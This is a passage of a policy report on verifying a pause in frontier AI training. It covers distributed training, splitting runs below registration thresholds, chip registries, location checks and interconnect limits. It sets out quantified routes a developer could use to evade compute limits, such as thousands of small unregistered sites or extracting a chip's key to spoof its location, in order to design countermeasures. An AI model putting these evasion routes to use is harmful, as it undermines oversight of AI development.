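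There is less evidence for RL. Kryś and colleagues expect RL to suit scattered sites well, but INTELLECT-2, which was trained this way, seems to perform worse than the model it started from. It is unclear whether the scattered training caused this.

### Whether public runs will catch up with the frontier

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of that, and it would have needed about 200 times as much computing as it used to reach 10^26 FLOP.

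Public runs are growing quickly. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, whose technical report came out about 15 months earlier. That is roughly a fivefold increase per year. But frontier training compute also grew four- to fivefold per year between 2010 and 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. If both rates continued, public runs would remain about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs. Two runs are far too few to establish a trend, though, and a single wealthy sponsor could change it.

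During a pause, frontier training runs would stop growing, so public runs could catch up. If the training compute of public runs kept growing fivefold per year, they would go from Covenant-72B's level to 10^26 FLOP in a little over three years, and to Grok 4's level in a little over four. A limit on training would therefore need to cover volunteers if the pause lasted several years, but not if it lasted a few months.

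One reason to expect the gap to close is that the methods have improved quickly. Covenant's contributors reportedly lost less time to communication than INTELLECT-1's, although their model was seven times larger. The quality penalty mostly shrinks as models grow, and the bandwidth needed can even fall, because a larger model does more computing per step for each number sent between sites. In simulations by Douillard and colleagues, 1 to 5 Gb/s was enough to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, whether the model had 1 billion or 100 billion parameters.

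On this view, public runs lack enough chips. Covenant averaged 17 contributors with eight B200s each, or about 340 H100-equivalents if a B200 does the work of 2.5 H100s. Kryś and colleagues mention that volunteers assembled far more hardware for Folding@home, a protein simulation project that had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, but they caution that training is a very different kind of work. They also expect large companies to keep their lead, since the companies can adopt any improvement that volunteers make and run it on more chips.

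The opposing argument is that adding volunteers means adding replicas, and each extra replica contributes less. Two replicas that train separately can reach different good solutions whose average is worse than either. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled how much computing distributed training wastes and found that this divergence was usually the largest loss, leaving between 15% and 90% of the computing effective in his scenarios. Averaging infrequently wasted only about 2% to 10%, and compression about 1%. With these losses combined, about 80% of a run's computing remained effective with two replicas, 60% with seven and 37% with 34.

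Rahman's estimates are probably too pessimistic. Charles and colleagues measured an efficiency of about 80% with eight replicas, using the conversion above. Rahman calculated 60% with seven replicas for a far larger model, although larger models should lose less efficiency. Rahman also describes most of the extrapolations as deliberately cautious. Nobody has published a direct test with dozens of replicas and hundreds of billions of parameters, so the loss at that scale is unknown.

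The number of replicas matters much less for a pausing developer, because the developer can make each replica larger. Covenant-72B had up to 20 replicas, each with the computing power of about 20 H100s. A developer with 20 sites of 5,000 H100s would have the same number of replicas and 250 times the computing power. A 10^26 FLOP run that would otherwise take a month would take about seven weeks if the developer needed extra training to make up for an efficiency of 60%, and about eleven weeks if the efficiency were 37%. The inefficiency would give a verifier more time to find the run, but it would not prevent the developer from finishing it.

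## Whether a large run can be split below a registration threshold

A verifier cannot inspect every computer, so it sets a registration threshold above which owners must report a cluster. It learns little about smaller clusters, so if a developer can train one model across many sites below the threshold, the verifier may never find out about the run.

### Compute structuring and its parallel in banking

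Researchers use the term "compute structuring" for splitting a training run to stay below a registration threshold. Kryś and colleagues describe a developer that divides a run into smaller jobs, which different cloud providers process in parallel. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes a simpler version in which one provider trains the model part of the way and the next continues from the checkpoint. This sequential version needs no special training method.

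Seferis and Fist compare both versions with splitting cash deposits to stay under a bank's reporting limit. Congress banned this in 1986, after several appeals courts had not treated it as a crime. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew that splitting deposits was illegal. Prosecutors often had no such evidence and had to drop many pending cases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*. Congress removed the requirement the same year, so prosecutors now have to show only that the defendant meant to avoid the report. A pause could copy the amended law by forbidding developers to split a run to avoid registration, whether or not they know of the ban.

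Seferis and Fist think regulators could probably detect a large run split across rented chips. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP, providers would flag any job above about 10^24. A regulator would then add up each customer's flagged jobs if they followed one another or exchanged a lot of data. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimated in 2024 that a customer would need more than ten providers to stay below a threshold, and few companies have enough chips to be one of them. But *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that this defence fails if a provider can't reliably tell training from other work. Seferis and Fist also concede that their method fails if the parallel jobs exchange almost no data. A developer that owns its sites also has no cloud provider to report it.

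### The argument against compute limits

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distributed training could make frontier runs physically undetectable within a decade, and calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. The argument depends on five premises:

1. The developer can get enough chips.
2. Nobody registers small sites.
3. Ordinary internet connections are fast enough to link them.
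4. The loss of quality is bearable.
5. Nothing else gives the operation away.

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tested much of this in a simulation. His colleagues there had drafted a treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be registered. He assumed that the developer keeps each site at or below 16 H100-equivalents, links the sites at 100 megabits per second (Mbps) and trains for up to 740 days.

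The time limit comes from a formula for the longest run worth starting. If a developer waits, it can use better chips, better methods and more money, so a very slow run loses to a faster one that starts later. The maximum length is

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumed that a treaty would slow growth to 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending. Converted to continuous rates, these add up to 0.49, so T is about two years.

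A two-year secret run therefore makes sense only if the pause binds nearly everyone and lasts that long. If only one company paused, its rivals would overtake its hidden run. In four and a half months, the same sites would do less than a fifth of the computing they would do in two years.

| Computing to match | Sites | Cost of hardware | Efficiency | Worth after adjustment for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
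| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Meta's Llama 3.1) | 625 | $441 million | 15% | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The two sites in the top row slightly overshoot their target. Rahman matches the round numbers to the draft treaty, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and concludes that a developer could evade all three at these prices. But the European and Californian laws don't require anyone to register clusters, so a developer evading them today could use much larger sites and spend less.

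### Enough chips, and nobody to register them

The 34 sites in the 10^25 FLOP run together hold about 540 H100-equivalents, which a frontier developer could easily obtain. The 10^26 FLOP run needs about 75,000. Epoch AI put the world's stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, so the larger run would need about 0.5% of that.

Getting the chips without leaving a record is harder. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A pausing developer may own plenty of chips too, but a verifier who knows its inventory would notice if 75,000 went missing. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects governments to find it considerably easier to track new chips than to find those already sold. Smuggled chips are the hardest to find because they may not appear in any sales records.

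Small sites currently go unregistered. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, would have required reports only on clusters that could do 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. A site with sixteen H100s needs about 22 kilowatts, too little to stand out. With fast 8-bit arithmetic, which most of Rahman's setups use, it does about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in 740 days. That is just below the total at which Seferis and Fist suggest flagging a rented job. A cloud provider might still flag the job for other reasons, such as the fast links between its servers.

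A low threshold is worth having even if a developer can get under it, because it makes splitting a run much slower and more expensive. Suppose the threshold were 750 H100s, roughly where the US rule on remote access begins, and a developer used 20 sites of that size with good business internet connections. Even with slower 16-bit arithmetic, the developer would finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 11 months if 60% of the computing were effective, or about 17 months at 37%. The hardware would cost around $760 million at Rahman's prices. With a threshold of 16 H100s, the same run would take 4,706 sites, two years and $3.8 billion.

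### Ordinary connections

An ordinary connection can carry the traffic for runs of up to at least 10^25 FLOP. Rahman calculated the cheapest hardware for a run of that size at several speeds.

| Speed of each site's connection | Sites | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbps | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |
| 30 Mbps | 168 | $119 million |
| 100 Mbps | 34 | $31 million |
| 1,000 Mbps | 16 | $13 million |

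The average American connection, at 310 Mbps down and 57 Mbps up, gives almost the same result as 100 Mbps in both directions. At that speed, splitting the run costs about three times as much as training in one place. Latency hardly matters, because sending an update takes far longer.

Slow connections are a much bigger handicap at 10^26 FLOP. In one data centre, 75,000 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic would finish the run in about 19 days, while Rahman's sites need 740 days. At 40% utilisation, their chips could do about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP in those 740 days, but in the simulated run they do only about 2.5 × 10^26, even before subtracting efficiency losses. They presumably spend the rest of the time waiting. The model is too large for one site, so the sites work in pairs, each holding half of it, and must constantly exchange results.

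### What the finished model would be worth

Rahman makes two deductions from the raw computing. The efficiency factor, η, covers the losses from spreading the work over many sites:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act.

The terms stand for averaging the replicas only every H steps, compressing their updates, combining replicas that have drifted apart, and compressing the results that sites exchange if they share one replica. The last term applies only when they do. For infrequent averaging he uses

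η_H = 1 − α × log₁₀(H),

where α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters α is about 0.05, so averaging every 50 steps leaves about 91% of the computing effective. Drift between replicas usually costs much more.

The quality factor, χ, covers a different problem. For a given amount of computing, there is a best balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. A small site has too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more text than is ideal, and each extra token teaches it less. For the 10^25 FLOP run, the two deductions give

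2.75 × 10^25 × 0.37 × 0.625 ≈ 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

In other words, a single data centre could produce an equally good model with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the ideal balance.

The 10^26 FLOP run loses much more efficiency. It trains a model with 180 billion parameters on 51 times the ideal amount of text. χ is only 0.21, so the run is equivalent to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Compared with the 10^25 FLOP run, the developer would spend over 120 times as much on hardware for 3.3 times as much effective computing.

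This is hard to reconcile with Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models". Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, also took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 24 times as much.

Rahman replies that the quality adjustment is too pessimistic for modest overtraining. Developers often deliberately train a small model for longer than is ideal because it takes less compute to run afterwards, and they can use the compute they save to let it reason for longer. That is a fair defence of the 10^25 FLOP run, which uses seven times the ideal amount of text, but 51 times the ideal amount is not modest overtraining.

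A better defence is that methods have improved since 2023. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 per year. Even at the slowest rate, three years of progress would make up for a 24-fold disadvantage, so 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP could now train a much better model than GPT-4. That model still wouldn't match one from a frontier developer that used the same methods with more computing. During a long pause, though, frontier models would stop improving, and a developer that secretly kept improving its methods could catch up.

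The run also needs an implausible amount of text. By the usual formula for training compute, it would use

2.5 × 10^26 ÷ (6 × 180 × 10^9) ≈ 2.3 × 10^14 tokens,

or 230 trillion. That is about 200 times what the volunteers used for Covenant-72B. Rahman acknowledges that he assumes a larger supply of fresh text than anyone has assembled from the open web, though he puts the need at tens of trillions of tokens. A real developer would have to repeat its text, and the simulation does not count the resulting loss.

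### How far the simulation can be trusted

Rahman fitted his main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. The 10^26 FLOP run has 11 times as many parameters. If its sites work in pairs, it also has about 2,350 replicas, almost 150 times as many.

Epoch AI's estimates give some independent support to Rahman's view that his extrapolations are mostly pessimistic. Epoch calculates that training across eight sites takes about 1.5 times as much computing as training at one site to produce an equally good model, and a naive extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives six times as much. Rahman's simulation gives a larger penalty than that with only 625 sites. After Covenant-72B, he also raised his assumption for how much sites can compress their updates from 16-fold to 150-fold, although that run had no centrally trained copy to compare with.

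The quality factor is less certain, and Rahman says the error could go either way. It relies on a scaling law that researchers fitted to runs of up to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. He is confident that distributed training can pass the legal thresholds but much less sure of the precise values above 10^26 FLOP. His confidence is reasonable for the smaller runs, because two sites or even 34 are not far beyond what people have tried, but any estimate for thousands of replicas is a guess.

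Rahman simulated pretraining because it is the hardest stage to spread across sites. Kryś and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning (RL) is easier to spread out because the model spends most of its time generating attempts and its weights need updating less often. Ten sites with 16 H100s each could do 10^24 FLOP of RL in about six months with 16-bit arithmetic, or three months with 8-bit. Even if a threshold of 16 H100s made secret pretraining impractical, it might not stop useful RL.

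### What thousands of sites would give away

The sceptics claim that nothing else would expose the operation. This is the strongest part of their argument when the run is small but the weakest when it is very large, because every extra site needs a building, a power connection and technicians who might talk.

Suppose each site has a 0.1% chance per year that somebody reports it or an inspector stumbles on it. The chance that at least one site comes to light within two years is

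1 − 0.999^(2 × number of sites).

The risk is 0.4% for two sites, about 7% for 34, and over 99.9% for 4,706. The 0.1% figure is invented and real risks are not independent, but exposure grows with the number of sites. A developer could shorten the run to reduce the time at risk, but would then need more sites to do the same computing.

Spending follows the same pattern. A frontier developer could probably hide $31 million among its ordinary hardware purchases, but Rahman expects investigators to notice secret purchases worth hundreds of millions or billions.

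Finding one site doesn't necessarily end the run, because newer training methods let the other sites continue without it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), Rahman's earlier summary of the work, adds that the operator of a small site could deny being part of anything larger. The draft treaty counted chips as one cluster if they were "networked to perform workloads together", so splitting a run was illegal from the start. But an inspector would still need evidence from the site linking it to the others.

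### A limit on memory as well as computing

Rahman's main technical remedy is an amendment that would also require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory built into AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. Some chips have a lot of memory relative to their computing power, so a site can stay within 16 H100-equivalents of computing and still hold a much larger model than 16 H100s could.

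Memory matters because training needs room for the corrections and the optimiser's running totals as well as the weights. In Rahman's figures this comes to about 14 bytes per parameter, so the largest model that fits on one unregistered site has

1,280 × 10^9 bytes ÷ 14 bytes ≈ 91 billion parameters,

compared with about 240 billion without the limit. The developer would have to overtrain a smaller model or divide a larger one between sites with slow connections.

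Rahman estimates that the developer would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about 50% more. The cost rises less than the number of sites because each site would hold fewer chips. MIRI's earlier summary said that the change "nearly doubles" the cost and closes the loophole. The later paper claims only that the change makes evasion more expensive and complicated.

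The amendment would mainly affect runs between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. In Rahman's results, the cheapest setups for runs of exactly those two sizes use sites with exactly 1,280 gigabytes, so the amendment would not change them. A developer could still pass 10^24 FLOP with two unregistered sites and $1.6 million of hardware.

The memory limit may be more useful against a pausing developer that wants to improve a model it already has. At 14 bytes per parameter, continuing to pretrain a single replica of a model the size of Microsoft's, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take the memory of 31 unregistered sites. At one byte per parameter, even running the model to generate attempts for RL would take the memory of more than two sites. The limit would not constrain smaller models. Kryś and colleagues cite a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory that can run a model with 671 billion parameters.

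Barnett thinks a memory limit "might be sufficient" against distributed training, and that if it isn't, governments could lower the size at which clusters need monitoring. That would be more intrusive. Rahman expects his amendment to spare ordinary research workstations and single servers, but chips are getting faster. A server with eight Nvidia B200 chips already has the computing power of about 20 H100s, so its owner would have to register it under the existing threshold of 16 H100s. A lower threshold would cover many more universities and small companies that have no plans to train a frontier model.

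## Counting chips, locating them and limiting their links

A registration threshold only works if the verifier knows who has chips. All four evasion routes require chips, whether the model is trained by an affiliate, through a cloud provider that rents to a front company, on a cluster abroad or across a string of small sites. A chip registry would therefore help against all of them by recording who holds each AI chip, where it is, and when it is sold or scrapped. Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Covert sites may be small and hard to find, whereas all the chips come from a few suppliers.

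A registry would help least against rented compute. It would correctly list the chips under the cloud provider's name, but the verifier would still need the provider's customer records to learn who was training on them. It would help more against a secret cluster, because the chips there would be missing from their registered location.

### Balancing the books

A registry works like a shop's stock records. The verifier starts with the number of chips made and subtracts every chip that somebody can account for:

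missing = made − in stock or transit − installed − scrapped.

Suppose manufacturers report making 1,000,000 chips. If sellers and shippers still have 40,000, inspectors have confirmed 930,000 in data centres, and owners can prove they scrapped 10,000, then 20,000 are unaccounted for.

The IAEA does the same calculation for plutonium and calls the result "material unaccounted for". Plants that handle plutonium as powder or liquid can't measure it exactly, so a small gap may be only measurement error. Chips are easier to count because they are separate objects with serial numbers. Inspectors need to check those numbers, or an owner could show them the same chips at two sites.

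A sale doesn't prove where the chips ended up. Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes a Bloomberg report of Nvidia Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, a server maker, confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. A registry based only on sales records would still list those chips in Malaysia.

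Scrapped chips are another weak point. Rahman cites Meta's experience of 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have

100,000 chips × 8,760 hours ÷ 50,000 ≈ 17,500 failures per year.

Technicians can repair many of these failures, but each one gives the owner a chance to write off a working chip. A registry should therefore make owners hand over failed chips or destroy them in front of an inspector.

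### The companies whose records matter

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the AI chips used outside China, and TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. TSMC also does most of the next step, advanced packaging, with help from firms such as ASE and Amkor. Packaging joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all the high-bandwidth memory outside China.

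The verifier can compare these companies' records. An Nvidia B200 has eight stacks of memory, so 8 million stacks should be enough for close to 1 million B200s, after allowing for defects. If Nvidia reported only 900,000, the verifier would ask what had happened to the other 800,000 stacks. The designer, the manufacturer and the memory suppliers would all have to falsify their records consistently to hide a batch of chips at the source.

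Chinese chips would not appear in these records. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column, claims that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, but gives no source. By Rahman's figures, Huawei's 910C does about 0.6 times the work of an H100. If all the chips were 910Cs, the total would equal almost 350,000 H100s. US export rules make these chips risky for an American developer to use, but a worldwide registry would need Huawei's records too.

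### How many missing chips are too many

Suppose 200,000 H100-equivalents are missing from the registry and someone uses all of them for one training run at 40% utilisation. In a day they do

200,000 chips × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP,

so they finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 15 days. Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock at the end of 2025 was 15.7 million H100-equivalents. A registry could therefore account for 98.7% of the chips and still miss enough for a frontier-scale run in about two weeks.

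| Share of the 2025 stock missing | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 200,000 | 15 days | 4 hours |
| 0.5% | 78,500 | 37 days | 9 hours |
| 0.1% | 15,700 | 6 months | 2 days |
| 0.05% | 7,850 | 1 year | 4 days |
| 0.01% | 1,570 | 5 years | 19 days |

If a pause lasts a year and forbids runs of 10^26 FLOP, the registry can lose track of at most about one chip in 2,000. The world's stock of chips has grown since 2025, so the tolerable share is now smaller. If the pause also has to prevent 10^24 FLOP of secret RL, about 80 missing H100s would be too many, and no registry could be that accurate.

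These figures assume the worst case, in which one developer has every missing chip. Most gaps would probably come from clerical errors, broken chips and forgotten boxes, scattered among thousands of owners. The verifier should therefore worry much more about 5,000 chips missing from one seller's deliveries than about 5,000 owners who have each lost one. A separate limit for the pausing developer also makes sense, because if it owns 2 million H100-equivalents, a 1.5% error in its inventory is 30,000, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in 98 days.

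Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can escape existing controls. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they could do 10^26 FLOP in three weeks.

The documented cases vary even more. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That is about 335 H100-equivalents at $40,000 each. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, which denies diverting chips. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China,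 according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. If the allegation is true, that would be about 62,500 H100-equivalents. These cases suggest that sales records alone could not keep losses below 0.05%, although smuggled chips in China are not necessarily available to an American developer.

### Finding a chip by timing its reply

A verifier can check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. Brass and Aarne proposed a method in 2024 that relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

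1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that key, and measures how long the round trip took.
4. The verifier calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered in half that time.

If the round trip takes t seconds and light travels at c = 300,000 kilometres per second, the distance d to the chip satisfies

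d ≤ c × t ÷ 2.

Each millisecond of the round trip therefore corresponds to a distance of at most 150 kilometres between the server and the chip. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

The real distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because light travels about a third slower in fibre, cables don't run in straight lines, and network equipment adds delays. Several servers can narrow down the area, but even one millisecond of delay leaves up to 150 kilometres of uncertainty. The method can often show which country or region a chip is in, but not which building.

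That is often enough for enforcing export controls, which mainly requires showing that a chip is not in China. It is less useful for verifying a pause, because a developer could move chips from a declared data centre to an undeclared one across town and the reply times would hardly change. The verifier would still need to count the chips in the declared data centre.

An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. Scher and Thiergart say the main danger is that someone extracts the chip's private key. Another computer could then answer from the declared location while the chip trained a model elsewhere. Even a genuine reply doesn't show who is using the chip or what it is computing.

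If a chip doesn't reply, it could be hidden, broken or switched off. Rahman argues that the authorities would be alerted if many chips stopped replying at once. A stronger version, offline licensing, stops a chip from working unless its owner regularly renews a licence, so a missing chip soon becomes useless. Rahman rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against companies but only moderately effective against states, which have more resources to smuggle or make untracked chips.

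### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Some Nvidia customers already use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. They install a program that sends data about each chip to Nvidia's cloud service. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's location software uses this data and network delays to estimate where chips are. Nvidia says the service can also check a chip's identity and whether anyone has altered its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The chip signs a record of its configuration, and Nvidia compares it with the expected values, daily or on demand. This check works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

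Nvidia originally described the service as optional. In late 2026 it reportedly began to require the software from Southeast Asian cloud providers that wanted to become official partners. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* says that in early December Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia also plans to visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties.

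The software covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were B200s, 100,000 chips would be less than 2% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The new requirement also leaves out American neoclouds and the clusters that American developers run for themselves, which a verifier would want to check first in a pause by OpenAI or Anthropic.

Congress may soon require chip tracking. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A House committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports, citing unnamed people, that negotiators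 had agreed by early December to keep it in the final defence package, which Congress still had to pass.

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed two alternatives to timed replies: periodic audits, or periodic certification by an American company that all its chips were accounted for. If the final law keeps the certification option, a pausing developer could meet the requirement for its own foreign cluster by certifying its own chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could move chips before a predictable audit. The committee's March 2026 text, which she quotes, gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and applies only to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries.

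The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. Its decision to make its own software compulsory supports the claim that tracking is feasible, but doesn't show that the software would work against a customer determined to fool it.

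A better objection is that tracking could drive customers to suppliers who don't require it. While in Congress, the Townhall columnist voted for a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, so the rules didn't apply to them. Reporting a chip's location is a smaller burden than getting a weapons licence, so the effect might be weaker. But if buyers switched to Huawei, a registry based on American companies' records would become less complete.

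### Chips that are already installed

A registry that covered only new chips would be nearly useless at first, because the chips that existed at the end of 2025 could together perform 10^26 FLOP in less than five hours at 40% utilisation. Rahman also warns that a developer could add old, unregistered chips to a declared cluster and push a run over the limit without the regulator noticing.

Many existing chips lack the firmware needed for secure location checks or offline licensing, so inspectors would have to count them in person. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. These steps need no new technology. Inspectors could cover 71% of the 2025 stock by starting with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The remaining 29%, about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, was spread among many more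 owners.

Governments could set a deadline for registering old chips and then ban the sale of any that remained unregistered. Nvidia could also limit repairs and software updates to registered chips. These measures would make unregistered chips harder to sell and maintain, but they would not reveal chips that owners intended to keep hidden.

Engineers could also add security hardware to existing machines. One design places a secure processor next to the AI chip, where it can record the chip's memory contents or control the chip's connections to other chips. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version would take less than two years to design and test. Installing it would still require access to every machine.

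### Limiting the links between groups of chips

Once a verifier has found the chips, it can try to stop them from training while still letting them serve customers. One way is to divide them into groups with fast links inside each group but only a slow connection to the outside. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips per group. Each group can run a model for customers on its own, but training across groups requires them to exchange corrections over that slow connection.

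Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. If a machine exchanges full corrections every ten seconds, it sends and receives about 260 gigabytes per second in total. A group of 72 chips answering customers' questions at 10,000 tokens per second each, with two bytes per token, produces

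72 × 10,000 × 2 = 1.44 million bytes per second,

or 1.44 megabytes per second (MB/s). Training needs roughly 180,000 times as much.

They tested the idea on two connected machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each, in a project supervised by Aaron Scher of MIRI. Their limit was 1 MB/s, low enough to make ordinary training across the two machines impractically slow. They also set up alerts for sustained traffic above that rate and for total traffic of more than 2 GB in an hour.

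| Work on the two machines | Traffic between them |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2,000 to 3,000 MB/s |
| DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps | Almost nothing, then bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Generating images | Up to 0.7 MB/s |
| Generating text | About 0.01 MB/s |

DiLoCo reduced total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still set off the alerts. Loading a model onto the chips also broke the limit, so inspectors would need to make an exception for it. They could do so because loading happens rarely and moves data in only one direction.

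The test is encouraging, but it used only four chips and a basic version of DiLoCo without compressed updates. At 1 MB/s, a 2-terabyte update for a trillion-parameter model would take 23 days to send. With the compression that Covenant-72B's contributors used, it would take about eight hours, or some 2,750 steps of ten seconds. That is over five times the interval in the test, so the model would probably be worse, but nobody has shown that such a run would fail. Reinforcement learning also weakens these limits, because it consists largely of inference.

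Small groups of chips may also lack the memory to train a large model. By Rahman's figure of 14 bytes per parameter, training a trillion-parameter model takes 14 terabytes of memory, but 128 H100s have only about 10. The developer would have to split each copy of the model between groups, which would then need to exchange far more data. A group of 128 B200s has enough memory for a whole copy, so the verifier would have to allow fewer chips per group as memory per chip grows.

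Rahman rejects limits on ordinary internet connections because there are too many customers to check and people would not accept much slower service. Limits inside declared data centres avoid both problems, and his simulation suggests they would seriously handicap training. In the simulation, reducing connection speeds from 100 to 10 megabits per second, still slightly faster than the limit in the test, made the hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run cost about 90 times as much.

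Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own version "trivially spoofable" because the monitoring software runs on the developer's machines, where the developer could alter the readings. Under a pause, inspectors would have to install slow network equipment that the developer can't change, seal it, and check for cables that bypass it.

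## Finding training that nobody has declared

If a chip registry shows that 20,000 chips are missing, the verifier still has to find the building they are in. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is fairly optimistic about such searches, because large-scale AI development needs a lot of physical equipment, which is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. That reasoning applies much less to a storeroom with 16 H100s than to a campus with 100,000.

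*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups methods partly by how much access they need. Inspectors need the host government's permission, while satellite operators can work without anyone's. The table gives rough sizes for each kind of outside evidence.

| Evidence | Smallest site it can usually reveal | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | About 10 megawatts, or 7,000 to 10,000 H100s | Data centres that don't run AI |
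| Heat images | Similar | Factories and cold stores that never close |
| Power records | About 10 megawatts | Cryptocurrency mines and smelters |
| Purchases and payments | Several thousand H100s | Lawful projects that a company keeps confidential |
| Construction and supplier records | Thousands of H100s | Ordinary data centres |
| Intelligence | No fixed size | Mistaken informants and other secret projects |
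| Challenge inspections | Any size, once there is an address | Lawful small clusters |

### Satellite pictures and heat

The 10-megawatt limit comes from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which equates it with 10,000 H100s at one kilowatt each. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the limit is equivalent to about 7,000.

Cooling equipment is the main clue. A building for 10,000 H100s can be as small as 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that normally serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

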